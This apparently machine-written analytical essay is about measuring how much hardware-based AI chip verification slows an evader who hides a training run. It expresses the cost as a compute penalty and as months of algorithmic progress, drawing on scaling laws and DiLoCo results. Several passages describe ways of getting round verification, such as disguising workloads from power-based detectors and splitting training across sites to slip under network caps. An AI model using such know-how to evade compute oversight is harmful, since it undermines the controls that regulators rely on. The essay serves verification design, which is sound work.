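# Measuring the cost of evading AI chip verification in effective compute and months of algorithmic progress

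## Why verification designs are compared by the costs they impose

Hardware-based verification checks what work AI chips do, using evidence from the chips, their network links or their power draw. Researchers have proposed it to back up limits on the largest AI training runs, within one country or between states that do not trust each other. No design so far would be certain to expose a violation. Several would still make a hidden training run slower or more wasteful than one done openly, and designs can be compared partly by the size of that handicap.

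### Training compute and the rules that refer to it

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, chips run text through the model in small fragments called tokens, compare the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A large training run repeats this for trillions of tokens. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, defines large-scale use as thousands of high-end chips running for several months, which is roughly what it takes to train a leading model.

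The size of a run, its training compute, is the total number of FLOP it needs. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, a single multiplication for instance. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition on the way to a prediction. Working out the adjustments costs about twice as much as the prediction did, so the usual estimate is

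training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

*Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025) gives two ways to estimate the total. An architecture-based estimate counts operations from the model's design, as the formula does. A hardware-based estimate uses the number of chips, how long they ran and how fast they worked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) connects the two with figures from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, for which 128 Nvidia H100 chips processed about 131,000 tokens every 6.2 seconds. By the formula, that is 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per batch, or about 400 trillion operations per second per chip. At that speed, 3,000 chips need a little over three months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, and 30,000 chips need the same time for 10²⁶.

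Those two numbers matter because governments have written them into rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). In the United States, an executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP from October 2023 until its repeal in January 2025, according to Rahman and Tajdari (2026). Their paper, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, also describes a proposed treaty that would restrict or prohibit training above set thresholds but not the everyday use of finished models.

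Compute serves as a proxy for capability because it is easier to monitor and control than the alternatives. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the reasons: large runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, states can deny each other advanced chips, and operations can be counted. Code and training data are harder to detect, restrict and count.

The stand-in is rough, and it becomes outdated as training compute grows. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. The largest run in its records, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times the EU's threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would soon pass that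 threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. More fundamentally, Ansari found that the EU, American and British arrangements all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none had an independent technical means of checking them.

### What the hardware can show

A verifier could draw on several kinds of evidence, including chips' records of their own activity. An H100 already counts its instructions, floating-point operations and link traffic, though Ansari points out that the designers meant these counters for debugging and did not harden them against tampering. Rahman and Tajdari distinguished training from other work with about 98% accuracy using nine built-in readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, without looking at the model or its data. Power draw can also be measured from outside the chip, where the operator's software cannot alter the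 reading. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to a chip's power supply and compared the current with earlier recordings of permitted work, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines readings from a whole facility's electricity meter. A verifier could also intercept the data that chips exchange over the network, or install equipment that caps how much they can exchange.

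Such measurements become more useful when the operator has to explain them. In compute accounting, the operator keeps a register of what its chips did and declares it. The verifier re-runs a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, checks that the results match, and adds up the chip time that the confirmed jobs account for. Network caps can rule out further chips, since a group of chips with almost no outside connection can contribute little to a run elsewhere. The operator then has to show that the remaining unexplained chip time is too small for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this a non-trivial argument, partly because chips often repeat operations during ordinary training to save memory, and so do more work than the job requires.

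Much of the verification technology is years from being ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could probably get around both the on-chip and the external devices until research on them has made substantial progress. Ansari cites an estimate that trustworthy on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. If a regime has to start earlier, its evidence will be imperfect, so it matters a good deal how much a violation slows the violator.

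### Detection and lost efficiency

A design can protect a limit by detecting a forbidden run, so that other states or a regulator can respond. It can also do so by making a hidden run inefficient, even if the run is never detected. Network caps are the clearest example of this second effect, which Scher and Thiergart quantify for one such cap.

In Scher and Thiergart's example, chips sit in groups of 128, and data moves freely within a group but hardly at all between groups. A group that only answers users' requests needs at most about 85 kilobytes a second of outside traffic, because text is compact. A group that takes part in a large training run has to share its adjustments for all 405 billion parameters after every batch, which takes about 131 gigabytes a second, some 1.5 million times as much. Scher and Thiergart then allow for training methods that need only a ten-thousandth of this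 traffic, or about 13 megabytes a second, and set the cap on traffic between groups at roughly a hundredth of that, 125 kilobytes a second. Large training is still possible under the cap but takes about a hundred times as long, so a three-month run would last 25 years. They present the figures as an illustration and expect large errors in several of the steps, but a hundredfold slowdown leaves room for error.

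Evidence used for detection can also slow an evader, meaning a developer that breaks the rule and tries not to be detected. Rahman and Tajdari expect evaders to lose throughput, the amount of training work that a set of chips completes per second. The size of the loss depends on the design. Scher and Thiergart were sceptical of several ways of classifying work from power or network readings because an evader might defeat them by accepting 20% slower training, which a state could tolerate.

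One report dismisses a 20% loss but considers a hundredfold loss a strong deterrent. Intuition is not much help in judging cases between the two, such as whether a design that makes a hidden run three times as expensive is worth having.

A comparison of designs has to include the burden on honest operators, because tight limits also hamper permitted work. Under the cap in the example, loading the Llama model onto a group of chips would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest opening the full connection periodically, perhaps once every 48 hours. The cap might also rule out services that handle images or video. Someone choosing between a strict cap and a loose one, or between a cap and a power meter, needs to know how much each extra burden on honest operators reduces what an evader can do. The chance of detection also matters, but it is a separate quantity, and a design that greatly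 limits evaders may still be poor at detecting them, or the reverse.

### Effective compute

Counting an evader's FLOP is not enough to determine what the evader loses, because the same number of FLOP can produce very different models. An Epoch AI essay on AI software gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took the same amount of compute to train as the much older GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The software, meaning the algorithms and the data, had changed between the two models.

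Researchers include this difference in a single quantity, effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency. Suppose a new training method needs half the compute of the old one to reach the same result. A developer whose chips can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in the time available can now train a model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old method. The developer's effective compute has doubled, even though the chips perform the same number of operations.

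Effective compute is always measured relative to a fixed method, here the old one, and a meter on a chip can't measure it. The example also assumes that the new method halves the compute needed for both small and large runs. Epoch AI warns that this is a simplification, since some improvements save a larger share of compute in larger runs.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Despite its name, it includes better data as well as better algorithms, and Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for most of the improvement. This progress is a problem for anyone enforcing a fixed FLOP threshold, because the capability that can be reached under the threshold keeps rising. Scher and Thiergart count algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification.

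Effective compute can also measure lost efficiency. If hiding a run wastes half of the compute, an evader who performs 10²⁵ FLOP gets a model worth 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the evader then adopts the new method from the example, which doubles effective compute, the hidden run again delivers what 10²⁵ FLOP would have delivered openly with the old method. The rate at which such improvements arrive, for which estimates differ widely, therefore determines how long the evader has to wait for algorithmic progress to make up for the waste. By then, the evader will not necessarily have caught up with an open developer, who can adopt the same improvements in the meantime.

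### Losses in different units

Verification designs can be compared only if the efficiency losses they impose are in the same unit, but studies of training efficiency report losses in different units. An engineer who measures a cluster's speed reports the loss as a percentage of throughput. A researcher who changes the training method and keeps the compute fixed reports the effect on pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting unseen text after the first stage of training. A data centre planner is more likely to report how many extra chips the job would need.

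Three hypothetical designs could hinder an evader in different ways. Design A halves the throughput of the evader's chips. Design B leaves the chips at full speed but makes the model slightly worse, with a pretraining loss of 2.03 where an open run would have reached 2.00. Design C forces the evader to use 60% more chips for the same job. Design A burdens the evader more than C, even though 50% is the smaller number, because an evader with halved throughput needs 100% more chips to finish on time. The phrase "20% slower" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the chips process 20% fewer tokens per second, which makes the run take 25% longer, or that the run takes 20% longer, which means the chips have lost only about 17% of their throughput.

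Design B is harder to assess because the importance of its 0.03 increase in loss depends on how much additional compute would bring the loss back down to 2.00. Each further reduction in loss tends to take more compute than the one before, so the same 0.03 can correspond to a modest amount of extra compute in a small run and a very large amount in a run near the frontier.

An evader could, in principle, make up for any of the three designs with more compute, so the same measure applies to each. This measure is the compute penalty, *M*, which is how many times more compute an evader needs than an open developer to reach the same result. *M* is 2 for design A, and 1.6 for design C if the extra chips run for the same time at the same speed. It can't be calculated for design B until someone supplies the curve that relates loss to compute for that kind of model.

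## From lost efficiency to a compute penalty

An evader can lose efficiency in two ways. The chips may process less text per second, as in design A, or the model may learn less from the same text, as in design B. Each kind of loss converts to a compute penalty differently. The total penalty is the product of the two, as long as neither already includes part of the other.

### Lost throughput

Suppose a hidden run loses a fraction *p* of its throughput, compared with an open run of the same model on the same chips. In each second the chips now complete only 1 − *p* of the work they would have done. The evader therefore needs 1/(1 − *p*) times as many chips, or has to run the same chips for that many times as long:

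M = 1/(1 − p).

A 50% loss gives a penalty of 2. The 20% loss that Scher and Thiergart thought a state could tolerate gives 1.25, and their hundredfold slowdown requires a 99% loss. The penalty rises slowly when losses are small and very steeply when they are large. Raising the loss from 10% to 20% increases *M* from 1.11 to 1.25, while raising it from 90% to 95% doubles *M* from 10 to 20. An error of a few points in *p* therefore has little effect on the estimate when *p* is low, but can ruin it when *p* is high.

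"Compute" in this formula must mean chip capacity, the FLOP that the chips would have put into an open run over the same period. An evader with a penalty of 2 needs twice the capacity for the same training, because half of it sits idle or does work that doesn't train the model. *p* should be calculated from the number of training tokens processed, because a measure of how busy the chips are would also count unrelated work. The baseline should be a well-run open training run. Open runs don't reach the chips' rated maximum either, so using that maximum as the baseline would count ordinary inefficiency as part of the penalty.

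*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) is mainly about recognising training from the current a chip draws, but it also measures how much training slows down when an operator tries to make it harder to recognise. On four open models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, throughput fell by 28.1% to 69.3%, which gives a penalty *p* of 1.4 to 3.3.

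Gargiulo and Kulp's runs were very small. They used a single chip, adjusted existing models on short texts instead of training new ones, and recorded five seconds at a time. A frontier run keeps thousands of chips working together for months and has bottlenecks, such as the network, that don't arise on a single chip. The figures also come from disguises that mostly failed against the strongest version of the detector, which still caught at least 98% of the altered runs. A disguise that worked might carry a larger penalty. But Gargiulo and Kulp tried only a handful of approaches, and a state with time to search might find one with a smaller penalty. A range of 1.4 to 3.3 is therefore reasonable for an example, but the actual penalty could be lower or higher.

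### Lost learning

Design B costs no throughput, so pricing it requires a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a model's loss to the resources that went into it. The most widely used one comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, which usually goes by the name of the model they built with it, Chinchilla. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and described the final loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens as

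L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

*E* is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is not fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the runs.

A developer with a given amount of compute, C = 6ND, has to divide it between a larger model and more data. With too much of either, the other term stays high. At the best division, *N* grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and *D* in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)), which makes both terms shrink at the same rate. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, write out the result, a curve in compute alone:

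L(C) = E + kC^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α + β).

The difference L − E is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) derives the same exponent and also assumes that compute is divided optimally between model size and data. An evader whose hardware forces it to train a model of the wrong size needs more compute than this curve predicts.

Now let the evader spend the same compute as an open developer and end up with a reducible loss *r* times as high. To get back to the open developer's result, the evader has to increase the compute from C to C′, where

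r × k(C′)^(−γ) = kC^(−γ), and so C′/C = r^(1/γ).

That ratio is the compute penalty for lost learning. Researchers use the same ratio to measure the gain from better training methods. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) defines a method's "compute multiplier" as the compute a rival method needs to reach a target loss, divided by the compute the method itself needs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) inverts the Chinchilla curve in the same way to measure the gain from dividing compute better between model size and data.

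Suppose reducible loss rises by 5%, so *r* = 1.05. The exponents published in the Chinchilla study, 0.34 and 0.28, give γ ≈ 0.154, so 1/γ is about 6.5. The compute penalty is then 1.05^6.5 ≈ 1.37, which means that offsetting this small rise in loss takes about 37% more compute.

The original exponents were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the colours of the points in a published chart and fitted the curve again. They got α = 0.348, β = 0.366 and an irreducible loss of 1.817, compared with 1.693 originally. The original researchers confirmed that the error arose because their fitting software had stopped before it reached the best fit. Their curve also implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected curve implies about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used to train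 Chinchilla.

With the corrected exponents, γ is 0.178 and the example comes to 1.31. Moving both exponents up or down together by their standard error of 0.02 gives values from 1.30 to 1.34. So for a known *r*, the choice of fit makes little difference.

The choice of fit matters more when a study reports the loss itself, because *r* then depends on *E*. Design B has a loss of 2.03 instead of 2.00. Under the original fit, its reducible loss rises from 0.307 to 0.337, about 10%, and the penalty is 1.8. Under the corrected fit, it rises from 0.183 to 0.213, about 16%, and the penalty is 2.3. With the corrected exponent, offsetting each percentage point takes less compute, but the total penalty is higher because less of the loss was reducible to begin with. The size of the run matters even more. On the corrected curve, a rise of 0.03 gives a penalty of 1.6 for a run of 10²² FLOP and about 9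 for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, though the larger run is far beyond the fitted data.

The compute penalty is easy to miscalculate when the rise in loss is given as a percentage of total loss. An earlier scaling study, led by Jared Kaplan in 2020, had no *E* in its formula and found that total loss falls as C^(−0.057). Pearce and Song trace part of its disagreement with Chinchilla to that missing term. By Kaplan's exponent, a 5% rise in total loss is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 2.4. The Chinchilla formula uses a percentage of reducible loss, so entering the same 5% there gives a factor of 1.31 and understates the penalty.

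It is unclear how far such curves can be trusted. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training and curve-fitting can change a study's conclusions considerably. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms Chinchilla's advice on dividing compute between parameters and tokens, but the penalty depends instead on how fast loss falls. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula, which had less than half of Chinchilla's error on one set of runs when predicting results for larger models or longer training.

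Frontier methods have also changed since 2022. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures that OpenAI had published for its own models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. A curve fitted to models from 2022 may no longer hold for developers whose loss is falling seven times as fast as before, so a verifier would do better to use a recent curve from the developers concerned.

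The curve also leaves out data shortages and reinforcement learning. Making up for lost learning takes more data as well as more chip time: a penalty of 1.37 means roughly 17% more parameters and 17% more tokens. An evader who has run out of fresh text must reuse old text, which teaches the model less. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a formula for this case, with a term for overfitting that Chinchilla lacks. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning, so a penalty calculated from it covers only pretraining.

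### When the two penalties multiply

Let an open run need C FLOP on chips that complete *s* FLOP of training work per second. It takes C/s seconds. The evader needs r^(1/γ) times as many FLOP, and the chips complete only (1 − p) × s of them per second. Dividing the evader's time by the open developer's gives

M = r^(1/γ) / (1 − p).

A run that loses half its throughput and ends with 5% more reducible loss has a penalty of 2 × 1.37, or about 2.7, with the original Chinchilla exponents and about 2.6 with the corrected ones. The factors multiply because the evader must also process the additional tokens at the reduced speed. The formula treats *p* as fixed, so the real penalty is higher if the enlarged run hits a bottleneck that the smaller one avoided.

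The throughput penalty can be multiplied by the penalty inferred from *r* only if *r* compares the two runs after the same number of tokens. If both runs instead train for three months, a hidden run at half the throughput processes half as many tokens, so its reducible loss ends up about 11% higher (2^0.154 = 1.11) even if it learns normally from each one. Inverting the scaling law converts that 11% into a penalty of 2, which is correct and already includes the lost throughput. Multiplying by another 2 would give 4 and count the same loss twice.

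Another mistake is to add together losses that an evader would choose between. In ordinary training, chips constantly exchange data, so slow links leave them waiting much of the time. Low-communication training removes most of this waiting by having each site work alone for a while before the sites exchange results, but it makes learning somewhat less efficient. In simulations of a 405-billion-parameter model, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) found that exchanging results once every 100 steps cut the link speed needed to keep chips busy half the time by a factor of about 60. An evader who switches to this method loses some learning efficiency and whatever time the chips still spend waiting. Adding the full waiting time of ordinary training would count waiting that the evader has avoided.

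Batch size, the amount of data a model processes between adjustments, raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Larger batches improve throughput by reducing the number of exchanges, but past a certain point the model learns less from each token. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) points out that the Chinchilla formula has no term for this. If the throughput figure comes from a run with large batches and the loss figure from a run with small ones, their product doesn't describe either run.

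In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) starts with raw operations and discounts them for efficiency, then for model quality. In one scenario, he estimates that widely dispersed training costs about three times as much as training on a single cluster.

### Learning losses in low-communication training

Open research on low-communication training is the best source of measured learning losses, because it aims to find out how much worse a model learns when its chips exchange less data. Charles and colleagues studied the best-known method, DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model, called a replica, and the sites periodically average their changes and continue from the result. The main experiments averaged every 30 steps, with one to eight replicas and models of up to 10 billion parameters. Each result was compared with ordinary training of the same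 model on the same number of tokens, so throughput doesn't affect the comparison and the difference in loss is purely a learning loss.

Charles and colleagues report that difference as a percentage of total loss, and their fitted curve has no *E*. In ordinary training they found that loss falls as N^(−0.0953). They always used 20 tokens per parameter, so compute is 6 × N × 20N = 120N², and loss falls as C^(−0.048). On that curve, a loss 1% higher costs a factor of 1.23 in compute. Their measured losses then convert into these penalties:

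| Model size (parameters) | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 million | 1.10 | 1.35 | 1.90 |
| 550 million | 1.03 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 2.4 billion | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
| 10 billion | 0.96 | 1.06 | not tested |

Splitting training across eight replicas nearly doubles the compute a small model needs, but adds 25% for a model with 2.4 billion parameters. If a verification design forces evaders to train on scattered groups of chips, testing it on the smallest of these models instead of the 2.4-billion-parameter one would make the extra compute they need look about three and a half times as large.

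The values below 1, which seem to show that hiding a run improves it, arise because the averaging step that DiLoCo adds helps training by itself. A single replica with that step also beat ordinary training at every size. A developer who isn't hiding a run could use the step too, so the proper baseline is the best method available to that developer. Measured against the single-replica runs, the penalty rises from 1.25 to 1.36 for eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters and from 1.06 to 1.11 for four replicas at 10 billion. The apparent gain from two replicas disappears.

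Penalties this close to 1 have to come from comparing pairs of trained models, because the fitted curve is not accurate enough to predict them. For ordinary training at 10 billion parameters, it predicts a loss of 2.02, but the measured loss was 2.09. Charles and colleagues regard predictions within a few per cent as good, which is reasonable for choosing training settings, but on their curve this 3.5% gap corresponds to a factor of two in compute, far more than the penalties themselves. The gap also suggests that the curve is flattening, in which case the penalties in the bottom row are slightly too low.

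Extrapolating to more sites is harder than extrapolating to larger models. The simplest formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their runs has each doubling of the replicas raising the loss by 0.8%, which takes about 18% more compute to offset, whatever the model's size. That formula can't reproduce the shrinking penalties in the table, and one that lets the effect of model size vary with the number of replicas predicted the 2.4-billion-parameter results better. Extrapolated to 128 replicas, the simple formula gives a loss about 6% higher than with one replica.

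*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tested 128 replicas on a model with 178 million parameters and found a much larger drop in efficiency. Its reported percentages imply a training loss of roughly 3.4 for standard DiLoCo, against 2.88 for ordinary training. Using the exponent above, that gap implies a compute penalty of more than 20 times, although the exponent comes from other models, so only the order of magnitude is reliable. A better rule for combining the replicas' changes lowered the loss by 5.8%, which is worth a factor of about 3.5 in compute. The penalty for using many sites can therefore be very large, but a single improvement in method can remove much of it. An estimate of *M* for a design that relies on scattering chips will need revising as this research advances.

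It is also unclear whether larger models always cope better. Charles and colleagues tested gaps of up to 300 steps between exchanges and found that larger models lost less from long gaps. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found the opposite when it extended the gap to 1,000 steps, which hardly affected a model with 160 million parameters but noticeably hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. Both results may be right over the ranges tested. Most such studies also measure only the loss, as *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) observes, and few check whether the resulting models do equally well on practical tasks after further training.

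The largest run by Charles and colleagues took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/800 of the EU's threshold. Their trend suggests that a frontier model split between two or four sites would have a learning penalty close to 1, so most of the evader's compute penalty would have to come from lost throughput. For a model spread over a hundred sites or more, the learning penalty could be larger than the penalty from lost throughput, but these experiments don't establish its value at that scale.

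## From a compute penalty to months

A compute penalty of 3 is hard to judge without knowing the equivalent delay, which is how long an evader would have to wait for algorithmic progress to cancel the penalty.

### The equivalent delay

Suppose an evader has a fixed set of chips that could train a certain model today in an open run. Hiding the run multiplies the compute it needs by *M*, which is more than the chips can supply. If algorithmic progress cuts the required compute by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* months it has cut it by g^(t/12). The hidden run becomes possible when that factor reaches *M*:

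g^(t/12) = M, and so t = 12 × ln M / ln g.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, but any base gives the same ratio. A penalty of *g* takes one year to cancel, and a penalty of *g*² takes two.

Many studies report a halving time instead, the number of months *h* in which the required compute falls by half. A penalty of 2 takes one halving to cancel and a penalty of 4 takes two, so

t = h × log₂ M, with h = 12 × ln 2 / ln g.

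If algorithmic progress runs at 3× a year, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 7.6 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* quotes an earlier estimate of eight months, or 2.83× a year. At that rate, a compute penalty of 3× takes 12.7 months to cancel.

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, converts gains measured over several years into doublings per year by dividing log₂ of the total gain by the number of years. Training efficiency for image classifiers, which doubled every 16 months, improved at 0.75 doublings a year. The price of using language models fell 280-fold over two years, which is 4.1 doublings a year. Lu warns against comparing the two rates directly, because the first concerns training and the second concerns the use of finished models. Using the second rate in the formula would shorten the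 delay for a penalty of 3 from 12 months to under five, although a fall in the price of using models doesn't reduce the compute that a hidden training run needs.

The table applies the formula to three invented verification designs at two rates of progress.

| Invented design | Delay at g = 3 | Delay at g = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty of 1.3 | 2.9 months | 1.4 months |
| Penalty of 3 | 12 months | 5.7 months |
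| Penalty of 10 | 25 months | 12 months |

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes a real case close to the 25 months in the bottom row. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic reported matching GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price. Cheaper chips account for some of that saving, so algorithmic progress alone would have taken somewhat longer to achieve it.

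At any single rate, ranking the designs by months of delay gives the same order as ranking them by penalty, because the logarithm always rises with *M*. *M* is therefore enough to find which design sets an evader back most. Converting to months makes the penalty easier to interpret, since a year may mean more to a government than a factor of 3. It also makes designs easier to combine, because delays add when penalties multiply. If the penalties of 1.3 and 3 multiply, the two designs would together impose a delay of about 15 months at *g* = 3.

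Comparing penalties in months can rank them incorrectly when the month figures come from different studies. In the table, "12 months" corresponds to both a penalty of 3 and a penalty of 10. A figure in months is therefore of little use without the rate of algorithmic progress used to calculate it.

### A wait and a standing lag

The equivalent delay is also how far the evader stays behind an open developer with the same resources. Suppose two developers each have chips that can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in the time available for a run, and one hides its run at a penalty of 3. Measured against today's methods, the open developer has an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP and the evader has a third of that. With *g* = 3, the evader reaches 10²⁵ after a year, but by then the open developer has reached 3 × 10²⁵. A year later, the evader is at 3 × 10²⁵ and the open developer is at 9 × 10²⁵, so the lag stays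 at 12 months.

Pilz and colleagues describe the same pattern among developers with different budgets. Better efficiency lets more developers reach a given performance (the access effect) and raises the performance each can reach (the performance effect). In their example, a large investor is the first to train a model with "Capability X". A medium-sized company does so later and an individual later still, and by then the large investor has a better model. A penalty of *M* puts an evader in the position of a developer with 1/*M* of the compute.

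A lag matters less where performance has a ceiling, as in the recognition of handwritten digits, which computers have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. The calculation also assumes that both developers get new methods at the same time, but Pilz and colleagues point out that leading companies had largely stopped publishing their methods by 2023. If an evader learns of each improvement six months late, those six months add to the lag from the penalty.

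Whether the wait or the lag matters more depends on what other developers are doing. If they all obey a treaty, nobody else is training openly above the limit, so the evader lags behind only a hypothetical rival. The treaty's members care more about the wait, which is how long the evader takes to reach the forbidden capability. If a domestic rule licenses some large runs, the evader has real competitors and stays behind them, so the lag matters more.

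The two periods are equal in the formula because it assumes that methods improve at the same rate whether or not anyone is ahead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, drops that assumption in a model of two rival countries. The follower starts six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader halts, this source dries up as the gap closes, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. In a simplified version where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the wait divided by the lag is

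(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u,

where *u* is how fast the follower gains from the leader's knowledge divided by how fast it gains from its own research, at the moment the leader halts. With nothing to learn from the leader, *u* is close to zero and the ratio is 1, as in the formula for equivalent delay. The six and 12 months are assumptions taken from a scenario, and the 81% follows from them, so Gan's figures don't measure any real country. But the mechanism is plausible, and it means that a treaty which stops open development could make an evader wait longer than the formula predicts.

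Neither period is a forecast of when dangerous capabilities will arrive. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) discusses Anthropic's decision to postpone a pretraining run by six weeks while continuing its research. The AI Futures Project's model predicts that this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

### Which growth rates to include

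So far the evader's chips have stayed the same. If the evader's compute also grows by a factor of *k* each year, effective compute grows by *g* × *k*, and the delay becomes

t = 12 × ln M / (ln g + ln k).

With *g* = 3 and compute growing fourfold a year, a penalty of 3 is a lag of about five months. The evader still gets a third of the effective compute of an open developer with the same chips, but that gap equals fewer months of growth when effective compute grows faster.

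The right value of *k* depends on what the evader can buy. Epoch AI estimates that the chip performance available per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which would apply to an evader who spends the same amount on new chips for each run. The fivefold annual growth in frontier training compute would apply to an evader who could keep up with the leading companies. At *g* = 3, a penalty of 3 gives these delays:

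| What improves | Growth in effective compute per year | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methods only, on fixed chips | 3× | 12 months |
| Methods, and chips bought on a constant budget | 4.5× | 8.8 months |
| Methods, and compute growing fourfold | 12× | 5.3 months |
| Methods, and compute growing at the frontier rate | 15× | 4.9 months |

Growth in training compute already includes better chips, so multiplying it by the growth in performance per dollar would count them twice. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by multiplying separate growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and rounds the result down to tenfold growth in effective compute a year. At that rate, a penalty of 3 corresponds to 5.7 months, the same as in the *g* = 10 column of the earlier table, although the growth in that column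 came from algorithms alone.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies this kind of conversion to whole countries, equating America's tenfold advantage in compute over China with a lead of one to two years. A two-year lead implies that effective compute grows about 3.2-fold a year, roughly what algorithmic progress alone would give at *g* = 3. A one-year lead implies tenfold growth, as in the estimate by Genewein and colleagues. The choice of growth rates could therefore account for the whole range. The essay also puts the expected increase in training costs from some safety rules at 1–2%. On the same scale, a 2% increase is equivalent to three to six days of lead.

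A single *k* also assumes that the evader's compute grows as fast as the open developer's, which a regime that tracks chip sales might prevent. Suppose both start with the same chips and the evader faces a penalty of 3, but only the open developer's compute grows fourfold a year. The evader's lag starts at 5.3 months, reaches 12 after one year and nearly 19 after two. After the first year, the freeze on new chips accounts for more of the lag than the original penalty does.

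Compute growth can shorten the time a follower needs to catch up, even when the gap stays the same. In Gan's model, both countries' compute keeps growing while they pause development. A follower that secretly resumes development at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. If it resumes after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. A penalty converted to months when an agreement is signed can therefore be out of date well before the agreement ends.

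### How errors carry through

Doubling *M* always adds one halving time to the delay. At *g* = 3, an evader whose penalty turns out to be 3 instead of 1.5 has to wait 12 months instead of 4.4. If the penalty is 30 instead of 15, the wait rises from 30 months to 37. The error is 7.6 months in both cases, but it matters much more for the weaker design.

An error in *g* changes every delay by the same proportion. Epoch AI has used a rate of 3× a year with a 90% confidence interval from 2 to 6. For a penalty of 3, that interval gives a delay of 7.4 to 19 months. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates from 3 to 60, and at 60 the same penalty gives a delay of 3.2 months. The estimates vary mostly because researchers disagree about what to measure, which a later section discusses. The formula also treats *g* as independent of the restriction, whereas *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under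 Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as depending on the compute available for experiments.

In practice, *M* and *g* are both uncertain. Gargiulo and Kulp's throughput losses gave values of *M* from 1.4 to 3.3. Combining the extremes of that range with those of Epoch AI's interval for *g* gives a delay of 2.3 to 21 months. This range is too wide, because the worst case for *M* is unlikely to coincide with the worst case for *g*. If both ranges were 90% intervals with independent errors, the delay would be between about 3 and 15 months. The range for *M* isn't a confidence interval, so even 3 to 15 months is probably too precise.

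### Why training for longer is not always an answer

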